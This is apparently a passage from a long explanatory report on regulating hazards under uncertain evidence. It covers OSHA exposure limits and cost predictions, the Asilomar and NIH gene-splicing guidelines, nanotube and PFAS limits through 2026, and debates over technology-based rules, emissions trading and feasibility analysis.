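The requirement to prove significant risk could leave workers exposed to similar dust with different protections. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills affected the body like dust in textile mills, and they unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to gather the evidence needed to measure the risk. But according to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA found in 1985 that it didn't have enough evidence that the oil mill dust posed a significant risk which lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

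### The attempt to update 428 limits at once

Most of OSHA's exposure limits dated from 1971, when it adopted existing lists in bulk. By the late 1980s, it had issued full health standards for only 24 individual chemicals, according to *OSHA Feasibility Regulatory Analyses*. The paper describes OSHA's plan to move faster by setting limits for hundreds of chemicals in a single rule, using limits recommended by a professional association of industrial hygienists and by the government's workplace health researchers. At its earlier pace, OSHA would have needed about 300 years to cover that many chemicals.

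OSHA issued the rule in January 1989, covering 428 substances. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down. The judges accepted that the agency could regulate many substances in one rule, but held that for each one it had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that the affected industries could comply. General findings about groups of chemicals were not enough. OSHA had avoided substance-by-substance analysis, the slowest part of its work, by copying a list of expert recommendations.

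The old limits came back into force, and OSHA returned to regulating one substance at a time. Its limit for butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, stayed at 1,000 ppm for 25 years, until OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) reduced it to 1 ppm, which the agency had by then judged feasible.

A list of rules compiled by the Office of Technology Assessment shows that OSHA's rulemaking slowed. From 1972 to 1978, OSHA issued nine lasting rules on particular toxic substances or groups of them, one of which covered 14 carcinogens. From the Benzene decision to the end of 1994, it issued six, three of which dealt with substances it had tried to regulate before.

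The need to prove risk before setting a standard explains part of this decline. Feasibility standards are usually faster to set, but OSHA lost much of that speed because it had to produce evidence about harm as well as about controls and costs in each industry, and defend both in court. Harm is easier to prove for a disease as visible as byssinosis than for a cancer that appears decades after exposure, and hardest to prove for a new chemical that nobody has studied.

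OSHA's rulemaking also slowed because its staff fell from about 3,000 in 1980 to 2,300 in 1994 and the White House budget office gained more influence over its rules. The Office of Technology Assessment found that foreign regulators worked faster partly because American law required much more detailed economic and technological analysis. Proving feasibility was therefore slow as well, particularly when a rule affected dozens of industries.

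### What OSHA predicted and what firms did

The Office of Technology Assessment also compared OSHA's predictions with the results of eight rules, three of which concerned accidents, not chemicals. For rules that affected many industries, the office sometimes studied only one industry.

| Rule and industry studied | Main controls expected | What firms did | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
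| Vinyl chloride, 1974: chemical and plastics makers | Sealing leaks, ventilation, new reactor designs | Used these, plus the stripping process | About $1 billion (consultant) | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978: textile mills | Enclosing and ventilating old machines | Also replaced or rebuilt machines to compete with imports | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978: smelters that recycle scrap | Rebuilt plants and new smelting methods | Relied mostly on respirators and hygiene | $150 million in investment | At most $20 million |
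| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | Ventilation and changes to sterilisers | Mostly as expected, often going below the limit | $24 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | Ventilation and enclosure | Mostly switched to low-formaldehyde resins | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Grain dust explosions, 1987: elevators and mills | Cleaning and dust control | As expected | $41–69 million a year | Unknown |
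| Power presses, 1988: manufacturers | Optional electronic sensors to start the press | Hardly any firm adopted them | $49–77 million a year | Almost nothing |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989: tall buildings | Wider choice of stabilising systems | Fewer new systems, because construction slumped | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | From a saving of $0.6 million to a cost of $0.4 million |

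OSHA was much better at judging whether an industry could comply than at predicting how it would comply or what it would spend. It was right about technical feasibility in seven of the eight cases and about economic feasibility in six. In six cases, industry had argued that the rule would cause unworkable problems, but the evidence gave that view much support only for the rule on lead. Eight rules cannot represent all of OSHA's work, but the office had deliberately included several that people expected to be difficult and expensive.

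OSHA often overestimated costs because it assumed that firms would add conventional equipment to existing plants. This assumption helped it in court, since judges wanted proof that controls worked, and ventilation had a long record. The agency had discussed low-formaldehyde resins and modern textile machinery during its hearings but left them out of its main estimates. But it greatly underestimated what ventilation would cost the few foundries that installed it.

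OSHA was too cautious about future technology when it regulated ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. Government researchers had recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm. OSHA chose 1 ppm in 1984 because instruments could not reliably measure much lower concentrations, although it acknowledged that a significant risk remained. Better instruments existed within about three years, partly because of concern about the rule. OSHA had apparently not examined whether they were coming.

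OSHA made the opposite mistake with its lead rule, expecting smelters to meet a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre within five years, partly by adopting a new smelting process called Bergsoe. The only American smelter of this type that used the process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead had also collapsed, leaving firms with less money to invest, while new EPA rules added to their costs. By 1994 most of these smelters still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. The spending in the table is therefore low because firms never installed some of the controls. Workers had less lead in their blood than in the 1970s, but much of the improvement came from respirators, better hygiene and the decline of lead in the environment.

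The power-press rule failed because OSHA, for safety, required an independent organisation to certify each press that used the new sensors, and none wanted the work because of the risk of lawsuits. OSHA based its economic analysis on research from the early 1980s and did not update it before issuing the rule in 1988.

These errors in estimated cost matter less under a feasibility test than under cost-benefit balancing. A textile industry that can survive paying $280 million a year can also survive paying $83 million, so OSHA's conclusion was correct even though its estimate was wrong. Under cost-benefit balancing, if the agency had valued the benefits at $150 million, the same error would have led it to reject a worthwhile rule. Scholars have since criticised feasibility tests for ignoring whether protection is worth its cost, but a regulator using OSHA's estimates to answer that question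 would often have relied on the wrong cost figure.

OSHA had little chance to correct its methods because it did not systematically collect information on what firms installed, what they paid or how much exposure fell after a rule took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a modest programme of follow-up studies would help, but doubted that OSHA could afford one without taking money from more urgent work.

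## Gene splicing, nanomaterials and PFAS: rules made before the harm was measured

Since the Benzene decision, OSHA has had to show a significant risk before it can limit a workplace chemical. Other American agencies have acted on much less evidence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued safety rules for gene splicing in 1976, when nobody knew of any harm it had caused. In 2013 the government's workplace health researchers recommended a limit for carbon nanotubes, though they knew of no workers who had become sick from them. In 2024 EPA limited six PFAS in drinking water. The PFAS family includes thousands of chemicals, most of which toxicologists have barely studied.

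### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from two different organisms, join the pieces and put them into a living cell, which copies the new genes every time it divides. They soon moved genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some of them feared that this "recombinant DNA" work might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether and how to resume them.

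Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms, and little about how long laboratory strains survived outdoors. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The organisers admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and proposed four levels of containment.

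| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Also no pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Also gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, and weakened bacteria |
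| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria |

The meeting ranked DNA from warm-blooded animals as riskier than DNA from fish or insects because it seemed more likely to conceal viruses that could infect people, although nobody had measured that likelihood. The meeting also recommended deferring some experiments, including the copying of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. The German clause on "the state of science and technology" likewise defers an activity when engineers cannot yet provide a necessary precaution.

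The containment level depended on a guess about danger, but a laboratory could comply by following a list of equipment and procedures, and nobody had to calculate how many bacteria could safely escape. AI companies later copied this approach for their own safeguards.

The weakened bacteria were the most promising of these precautions. Participants realised they could breed strains unable to multiply outside the laboratory, and they expected these strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers could test whether such a strain survived outside without knowing what an inserted gene would do there. Berg and colleagues insisted on rigorous tests before anyone relied on these strains.

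### The 1976 guidelines and their critics

An NIH committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the Asilomar proposals into detailed guidelines. Its July draft drew many critical letters, most complaining that it was too lax and others that it was too strict. The committee then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the NIH guidelines did.

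The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. A caption to a US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare photograph describes P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and P4 as one specially designed for potentially harmful or epidemic microbes. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and any deliberate release of the new organisms. They applied only to NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to follow them.

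Members of the public had urged NIH to study the environmental effects before it acted. Fredrickson issued the guidelines first, reasoning that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. NIH published the study two months later in *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). It calls the hazards speculative and reports no known case of the technique creating a hazardous agent.

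NIH had some theoretical grounds for optimism. Foreign genes would probably slow a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that a new strain that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitor would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or just over eight days at one generation an hour. But this reasoning fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, for example by making it resistant to an antibiotic or able to digest a new nutrient. NIH conceded that its confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

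Some members of Congress wanted more control. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes bills introduced in 1977 and 1978 that ranged from a ban on all recombinant DNA research pending a risk assessment to a licensing system for laboratories. Four committees held hearings, but no bill reached a vote in the full House or Senate. Several states and towns passed their own rules.

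### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

The Asilomar participants had wanted strict protection at first, with changes as knowledge improved. By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive. The revised guidelines it issued that December required NIH to publish each further proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists.

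In January 1980 NIH reduced the physical containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. It reduced containment for other work that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

Johnson attributes the change to experience. After about ten years of work with recombinant DNA, many people believed the early estimates had exaggerated the risk. NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess the risks until April 1979, after it had begun relaxing its rules. Such experience is better evidence about routine experiments than about rare or new ones, and NIH gave researchers the most freedom with the strain they knew best.

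In April 1981 the scientists David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the guidelines voluntary and ending all penalties for breaking them. A working group rejected a voluntary code. Its chair, Susan Gottesman, proposed an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required advance review of certain experiments. The advisory committee approved her alternative by 17 to 3, and NIH adopted it in April 1982.

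NIH had reissued its guidelines five times in less than four years. OSHA needed almost ten years to lower a single limit, for benzene, and keep it in force. NIH could move faster partly because it was attaching conditions to its own grants and did not have to prove in court that each precaution was necessary. This freedom also made it easier for NIH to relax its rules too soon, and many of its advisers wanted to do the research.

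### Control banding for nanomaterials

Employers face a similar lack of evidence when they use nanomaterials, which contain particles or fibres less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. Manufacturers can vary the size, shape and coating of a particle, and each change may alter what it does in the lungs. Most of these materials have no exposure limit of their own.

Control banding lets an employer choose precautions for a nanomaterial that has no exposure limit. The employer assigns the material to a hazard band using whatever is known about it, such as whether it dissolves, whether its particles are long and thin, and how toxic the same substance is in larger pieces. The employer also assigns the task to an exposure band, based on how much material people handle, how often, and how easily it gets into the air. A chart gives a level of control for each combination of bands, typically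 ranging from general ventilation, through an extraction hood, to a sealed process. For the worst combinations, the entry may be to consult a specialist.

Suppose a company buys a powder whose long, thin, insoluble fibres put it in a high hazard band. A technician who weighs out a gram each week might need an extraction hood, while a worker who empties sacks of it all day might need a sealed process. If the supplier delivers the fibres mixed into a liquid, less can become airborne, and ordinary ventilation may be enough unless someone sprays the liquid. A cautious scheme treats an unknown property as hazardous, so the employer has a reason to test the material or ask the supplier for data.

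Like the Asilomar levels, this method requires a rough ranking of hazards and a list of controls that work. It does not require a dose-response relation, so it cannot estimate the remaining risk. It can also mislead if a new material behaves differently from the familiar ones that experts used to draw up the bands.

A related method, occupational exposure banding, assigns a material a range of concentrations in air instead of a set of controls. A January 2025 case study (listed in Niang, 2025) applied the method to graphene, a form of carbon in very thin sheets.

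### Why the nanotube limit is 1 microgram

Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon used in batteries, electronics and plastics. Researchers had enough animal data on them to attempt a numerical limit. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which advises OSHA but cannot make binding rules, recommended a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

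NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013) reviews 54 animal studies of nanotubes and nanofibres. Of these, 44 found lung inflammation and 25 found scarring (fibrosis). In some experiments the scarring appeared within weeks and persisted. Nanotubes were at least as potent as silica or asbestos in the studies that compared them. NIOSH knew of no reports of illness among workers, but few people had worked with nanotubes for long.

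NIOSH estimated a safe level in two ways. One method allowed for some risk at any exposure. Two 90-day studies of rats implied, on cautious assumptions, that breathing between 0.2 and 2 micrograms throughout a 45-year career would give early lung damage to an extra 10 per cent of workers. The other method assumed a threshold. NIOSH converted the doses in the animal studies into human exposures of about 4 to 18 micrograms, then divided them by uncertainty factors of 20 to 60. The extremes are:

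4 ÷ 60 = about 0.07 micrograms per cubic metre

18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 micrograms per cubic metre

A limit based only on these calculations would therefore have been below 1 microgram. NIOSH chose 1 because its standard method, which measures the carbon collected on a filter, could not reliably measure less. Air also contains carbon from sources such as diesel soot, and one study found about 0.5 micrograms outdoors, so an inspector would have struggled to tell a very low level of nanotubes from the background.

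In a 2010 draft, NIOSH proposed a limit of 7 micrograms because that was the lowest level its method could then measure, although it already thought exposures below 1 microgram might be harmful. It cut the limit to 1 microgram three years later, after instruments improved. OSHA's limits for vinyl chloride and ethylene oxide also depended on what instruments could detect. These limits are technology-based in an unusual sense, because they depend on the technology for measuring the hazard rather than the technology for controlling it.

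NIOSH published its estimates of the extra risk that would remain for someone who breathed 1 microgram throughout a working life:

| Lung change, as seen in rats under a microscope | Best estimates | Upper estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or worse | 2.4 to 33% | 5.3 to 54% |
| Slight or mild | 0.23 to 10% | 0.53 to 16% |

The ranges are wide because the studies used different nanotubes and nobody knew how well human lungs would clear them. The percentages describe early changes that might never make a worker short of breath, so they cannot be compared with the 1 in 1,000 risk of death in the Benzene decision. For titanium dioxide, a white pigment, NIOSH was able to recommend limits that kept the estimated extra risk of lung cancer below 1 in 1,000, according to *Applying Translational Science Approaches to Protect Workers Exposed to Nanomaterials*.

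NIOSH had not established that every user of nanotubes could meet the limit. It expected that most could do so with enclosures and air extraction, since airborne nanotubes behave much like other fine dusts, and it advised employers to reduce exposure further if they could. The limit applied to all nanotubes, although researchers had tested only a fraction of the types on the market. Without a specific limit, employers might have relied on OSHA's limit for graphite, which is 5,000 times higher.

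### Evidence on nanotubes since 2013

Later research has not settled how dangerous nanotubes are. In 2014 experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type as possibly carcinogenic but could not classify the rest, according to the National Law Review's *IARC Publishes Monograph on Carbon Nanotubes, Fluoro-Edenite, and Silicon Carbide*. Studies of workers found signs of inflammation and other changes, but *Physicochemical characterization and genotoxicity of the broad class of carbon nanotubes* describes these as generally mild, with no consistent pattern. The average worker had by then handled nanotubes for just under ten years, too short a time to reveal a disease that develops as slowly as those caused by asbestos.

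Other scientists have calculated higher limits from animal data. *Carbon Nanotubes* calculates a limit of about 10 micrograms, ten times NIOSH's figure, and proposals available to NIOSH in 2013 already ranged from 1 to 50. NIOSH has kept its limit despite this disagreement, partly because the limit never depended on an exact safe dose. The limit is low enough to affect actual workplaces. *Pulmonary Toxicity of Long, Thick MWCNT and Very Long, Thin Carboxylated MWCNT* cites measurements from 12 American sites where daily exposure averaged 1 microgram, equal to the limit, but reached 44 for some workers.

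EPA can restrict new chemicals before they reach the market, but it still regulates nanotubes product by product. Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)* reports a July 2026 rule that covers only the nanotubes described in one manufacturer's notice.

### PFAS: a goal of zero and a limit of 4

PFAS are a large family of man-made chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds make them useful in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, but also extremely slow to break down. Researchers have found them in many American water supplies.

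The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set two figures for a contaminant, an unenforceable health goal and a legal limit. The goal is the level at which EPA expects no harm to health, with a margin of safety, and EPA may not consider cost in setting it. EPA must then set the legal limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking treatment, measurement and cost into account. An OSHA limit, by contrast, combines health and feasibility in a single number.

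In April 2024 EPA set goals and limits for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-studied PFAS, in drinking water. It considered both likely to cause cancer in humans and assumed that no exposure was safe, so it set both goals at zero. It set both limits at 4 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration it thought laboratories across the country could reliably measure. As with nanotubes, the limit is therefore based on what inspectors can measure, and water that meets it may still carry some risk. EPA published both figures, so people can see the gap between the goal and the limit.

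The rule also set a limit of 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX (or HFPO-DA), according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026). EPA judged that level both safe and feasible, so for these three chemicals the limit was the same as the goal. A separate limit covered mixtures of these chemicals and a fourth, PFBS.

To apply the limit on mixtures, a water company divides the concentration of each chemical by the level EPA considers safe for it, then adds the results. The total, called the hazard index, may not exceed 1. If water contains 6 parts per trillion of PFNA and 6 of GenX, each meets its own limit of 10, but together they do not:

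6/10 + 6/10 = 1.2

The calculation assumes that the chemicals' effects add up. It lets EPA regulate an untested combination, as long as someone has worked out a safe level for each chemical in it.

### The PFAS limits in late 2026

Water companies had until 2027 to complete their first tests and until 2029 to meet the limits. Utilities and industry challenged the rule in court, and after the change of president EPA stopped defending part of it. According to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington in September 2025 to strike down everything except the limits for PFOA and PFOS. EPA argued that it had not followed the Act's public comment procedure. In January 2026 the court refused to strike down those parts without a full hearing, and in March it refused to put that part of the case on hold while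 EPA wrote a new rule. The judges heard the whole case on 18 September.

On 18 May 2026 EPA proposed two rules of its own. One would withdraw the limits for the other three chemicals and for mixtures. The other would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let water companies request two more years, until 2031, to meet them. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) explains that companies need time to measure the contamination, choose and test equipment, and find money and staff. Jones reported on 21 November that EPA had completed neither rule, so all the 2024 requirements still applied.

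NIH relaxed its guidelines because scientists had come to think the hazard was smaller. EPA has different reasons for these proposals. Its argument in court concerned its own procedure, and it proposes the extension because of water companies' practical difficulties. The Act makes it hard to weaken a limit, since any revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. EPA therefore proposes to cancel both the limits and its original decisions to regulate the chemicals.

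### Thousands of related chemicals

The 2024 rule covers six PFAS out of thousands. Before regulating a drinking water contaminant, EPA must normally show that it may harm health, that it occurs often enough in water supplies to matter, and that regulation would reduce the risk. The Act requires EPA to decide whether to regulate at least five contaminants every five years. At that minimum rate, EPA would need 1,000 years to decide on 1,000 PFAS, even if it considered nothing else. Manufacturers can replace a regulated chemical with a closely related one much faster, as they did with PCBs.

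A single limit on the total amount of PFAS would prevent such substitutions. EPA would not need a safe level for each chemical, but it would have to assume that untested chemicals resemble the studied ones. A total limit could be too strict for some mixtures and too lax for others. NIOSH made a similar assumption when it applied one limit to every type of nanotube.

EPA could also set technology-based limits under the Clean Water Act for factories that release PFAS. One treatment may remove several PFAS at once, including untested ones, but EPA would first have to survey the industries that discharge them. In September 2026, two former EPA officials said the Trump administration had stalled such a survey (PBS News, *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026).

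## The dispute over cost, innovation and information from 1985

By the mid-1980s EPA had spent more than ten years writing technology-based limits, and economists had estimated how much money other methods could save. In 1985 two law professors, Ackerman and Stewart, used that research to argue for tradeable pollution permits. In *Reforming Environmental Law*, which they revised in 1988, they made five criticisms of the BAT approach.

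They argued that uniform limits waste billions of dollars a year because the limits don't vary with what each plant pays to cut pollution or how much harm the pollution does in each place. BAT also penalises new plants and products, which face stricter limits and long approval procedures, while the owners of old plants can use lawsuits to delay or weaken their limits. It spreads existing controls but gives firms little reason to invent better ones. It requires officials to settle engineering and economic questions for hundreds of thousands of sources, and firms often find it cheaper to fight the answers in court than to comply. An agency that regulates "to the hilt" whatever reaches its agenda may neglect a worse hazard that scientists discover later. Because each substance takes so much work, the agency also has a motive to keep its agenda short.

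### What the cost comparisons measured

An invented case shows how a uniform rule can waste money. Two factories must together cut their discharges of solvent Q by 20 kg a day. The first can remove a kilogram for $100 and the second for $500. If each must remove 10 kg, the daily cost is:

(10 × $100) + (10 × $500) = $6,000

If the first factory removed all 20 kg, the river would be just as clean for $2,000, so the uniform rule costs three times as much as the cheapest solution. If both factories paid $300 a kilogram, the uniform rule would cost no more than any other way of dividing the 20 kg between them.

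Ackerman and Stewart counted twelve studies that compared the cost of traditional regulation of air pollutants with the least-cost solution. In seven, traditional regulation cost more than four times as much. In four it cost about 75 per cent more, and in one only 7 per cent more. These groups are crude, since one of the four, a study of Baltimore, found that traditional regulation cost at least twice as much.

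The 7 per cent figure came from a study of sulphates in Los Angeles, where regulators had not required scrubbers, an expensive control. The city's air was also so far from its target that every source had to cut about as much as it could, leaving little to gain from shifting cuts between plants. Ackerman and Stewart left out a study of Cleveland, which found large savings in meeting local goals for sulphur dioxide but much smaller ones if the city also had to make its share of the cuts needed to reduce acid rain. The comparisons are therefore strongest for moderate targets and weaker for hazards that require nearly all the control industry can manage.

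The evidence on water was thinner. Three studies covered only oxygen-consuming waste, and they used as their benchmark a rule requiring every discharger to cut its waste by the same percentage, which only roughly resembles BAT. The uniform rule cost more than twice the minimum in four of their 14 estimates, 40 to 60 per cent above the minimum in six, and 12 to 40 per cent above it in the other four.

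Ackerman and Stewart admitted that such studies could not give a precise national total. The models left out equipment that firms had already bought, so they overstated short-run savings. Ackerman and Stewart thought the models also understated long-run savings because they left out innovation. The two professors calculated that even if reform cut costs by only a third, the country would save more than $15 billion of the $50 billion it spent each year on air and water pollution control.

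### The case for uniform limits

A computer model can find the least-cost solution because the modeller supplies every plant's costs, which a regulator doesn't have. Howard Latin, another law professor, argued in 1985 that finely tuned rules need knowledge that agencies lack. According to Ackerman and Stewart, he feared that reform would be too cumbersome to administer and would endanger a system that did reduce pollution. In the invented case, an agency that mixed up the two factories' costs would order the second to remove all 20 kg, for $10,000 a day, which is $4,000 more than under the uniform rule. Latin's argument works well against officials who tailor limits to each plant, but less well against tradeable permits, because factory managers know their own costs.

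Shapiro and McGarity (1991), in *Not So Paradoxical*, defended technology-based rules as quicker to write, easier to enforce and more equal in their treatment of firms. Wagner made a similar case in 2000, adding that such rules express a moral demand that firms do their best when health is at stake. Enforcement is the strongest of these points, because an inspector can compare a discharge with a numerical limit, and the firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its waste did no harm.

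The record on speed is mixed. EPA was slow to issue technology-based limits on toxic discharges, but they covered far more pollutants than the health-based programme they replaced.

Congress set separate standards for new plants, so the argument for equal treatment does not resolve the complaint about them. Designing controls into a new plant usually costs less than altering an old one, which justifies somewhat stricter standards for new plants. But if the difference is too large, owners will keep old, dirty plants running.

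The criticism about priorities applies at least as well to health-based rules. EPA kept its list of toxic air pollutants short partly because it feared what such rules might require.

### Does regulation produce innovation?

In *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) distinguish innovation, the first commercially successful use of a new technical idea, from diffusion, its later spread to other firms. An EPA limit based on what good plants already do mainly produces diffusion. Ashford and colleagues largely agree with Ackerman and Stewart on this point.

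They disagree about what a stricter rule can do. In their view, stringency affects innovation more than any other feature of a rule. A rule is stringent if it requires a large cut in exposure, if compliance using existing controls would be expensive, or if firms have to change their technology substantially. Such a rule may lead a firm to find a new method that gives the same protection for less money, or more protection for the same money. Most American health and environmental standards of the early 1970s required only what existing technology could achieve, so their poor record on innovation is not evidence of what stricter ones would have done.

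Firms may respond before a rule exists. When the government first expressed concern about PCBs, years before it regulated them, their original maker and other chemical companies began looking for substitutes. Most firms that made asbestos products also substantially complied with OSHA's asbestos rule years before the agency issued it. They could have acted because they expected regulation, or the rule could have required little beyond what they already planned. Ashford and colleagues think some uncertainty about future rules is useful, because a firm that knows exactly what officials will require does the minimum. Too much uncertainty can lead firms to do nothing.

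A regulator that wants to force innovation has to forecast what industry could develop. Ashford and colleagues advise officials to study how the industry has innovated, what its suppliers and possible rivals could develop, and how similar industries responded to regulation. Forecasting is harder than surveying equipment in use, as OSHA's mistake about lead smelters showed.

Tradeable permits should in theory give firms a steadier incentive to cut emissions than BAT limits do. A firm that cuts its emissions below a BAT limit gains nothing from the extra reduction, and may show the regulator that a stricter limit is possible. If it could sell its unused permits, it would be paid for every further kilogram it cut. But Colburn (2017), in *Technology-Based?*, cites a 2002 review by Timothy Malloy that found "surprisingly little empirical support" for the idea that either trading or conventional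 rules lead to continuous innovation. Colburn also cites a 2000 comparison of predicted and actual costs, which found that regulators overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, mostly because they ignored innovation. Firms evidently do find cheaper ways to comply, but the evidence does not establish which kind of rule most encourages them to look.

### What emissions trading needs to know

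Under Ackerman and Stewart's plan, EPA would auction permits for each watershed and air quality region, and firms could resell them. In the invented case, the second factory would pay the first between $100 and $500 a kilogram to cut pollution in its place. EPA would no longer have to determine the best technology for each industry or predict which plants could afford it.

The agency would estimate how much pollution the law already allowed in each region, run the auctions, keep a register of permit owners, and penalise firms that discharged more than they had paid for. Penalising firms requires good measurements of what each source releases, and EPA did not have them. In 1979 Congress's auditors examined 921 large air polluters that officials had recorded as complying and found 200 in breach of their permits. Ackerman and Stewart expected auctions to correct this, because the agency would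 lose income if firms could pollute illegally without getting caught and so bid less for permits.

A regulator who uses trading still has to work out what total is safe. Ackerman and Stewart proposed to start by adding up the amounts in existing permits, which EPA had based largely on BAT. Suppose the three factories on the river from the first section each hold a permit for 30 kg of Q. The total for trading would be 90 kg, although the river can safely carry only 70 kg. Trading would not lower that total. To set it at 70 kg, the regulator would need the rat study, the river's flow and a margin of safety.

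The plan separates the choice of a total from the choice of who makes the cuts. Ackerman and Stewart hoped the public could then debate how clean the environment should be, without what they called "technocratic mumbo-jumbo" about control equipment. Trades matter little if a pollutant mixes evenly through a region. But if it mainly harms people next to the plant, trades can concentrate it in a neighbourhood where several factories have bought the right to release it. A regulator who wants to prevent this has to know who is exposed.

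### Feasibility against cost-benefit analysis

In 2010 the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner criticized the feasibility test itself in *Against Feasibility Analysis*. The paper examines one OSHA rule and one EPA rule and concludes that the test leads to both too much regulation and too little. The test ignores what consumers pay as long as plants stay open, so it can require heavy spending for a small gain in safety. It can also block a rule that would close a very dangerous industry.

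Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, answers that it matters who bears a cost. Suppose preventing one death from cancer costs television makers $10 million. If they sell a million sets a year, each buyer pays $10 more, which hardly anyone will notice. If the same $10 million closes most of the industry, 10,000 people lose their jobs. Cost-benefit analysis usually treats the two cases alike, but a feasibility test requires the rule in the first case and rejects it in the second. Masur and Posner reply that cost-benefit analysis could count the hardship of losing a job. Driesen notes that an agency would then have to predict plant closures, which is the part of feasibility analysis that Masur and Posner consider unreliable.

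Both sides use OSHA's 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer. Driesen sets out OSHA's estimates for six possible limits:

| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

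For five of the six limits, the cost falls within the range of possible benefits. A limit of 1 has the largest net benefit, about $830 million, under the highest benefit estimates. Under the lowest estimates, costs exceed benefits at every limit, and a limit of 20 has the smallest net loss. Masur and Posner placed the best limit between 1 and 10.

OSHA's feasibility analysis supported a limit of 5 because a limit of 1 threatened the survival of at least one industry. OSHA set a single limit for every industry that used chromium, so the industry least able to meet a stricter limit determined how much protection workers in all the others received. A court upheld that choice, but a regulator who grouped the industries differently could have reached a different limit from the same facts. Masur and Posner made this objection to feasibility tests in general.

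Driesen replies that categories affect cost-benefit analysis too. EPA's whole rule to phase out asbestos would have saved 148 or 202 lives at about $2 million to $4 million each. A court that looked at asbestos pipe alone found a cost of $43 million to $76 million for each life and struck the rule down. An economist could answer that the separate figure was an improvement because it showed which part of the ban saved few lives for the money.

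Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, defends the chromium limit by comparing individuals. Moving from 10 micrograms to 5 reduced a worker's annual risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. OSHA valued a life at $6.8 million, so for each worker the change was worth:

(1/769 − 1/1,521) × $6.8 million = about $4,400

Millions of consumers would probably bear the extra cost of up to $112 million, at less than $100 each. Waisman thinks fairness requires them to pay even if total costs exceed total benefits.

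This defence requires an estimate of the risk. So does Waisman's case for sparing an industry that cannot afford more protection, because it applies only if the industry does more good than harm overall. Regulators have such an estimate, however uncertain, for a well-studied carcinogen. When a hazard is novel, they can still work out what firms are able to do, but they cannot tell whether the industry deserves to be spared.

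### When a health-based limit is the laxer one

Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argued in 2014 that a limit based only on health can be laxer than the one cost-benefit analysis would recommend, although people often assume it must be stricter. For a pollutant with no safe level, a regulator who must ignore cost may stop at a risk that seems tolerable, even when reducing it further would cost little.

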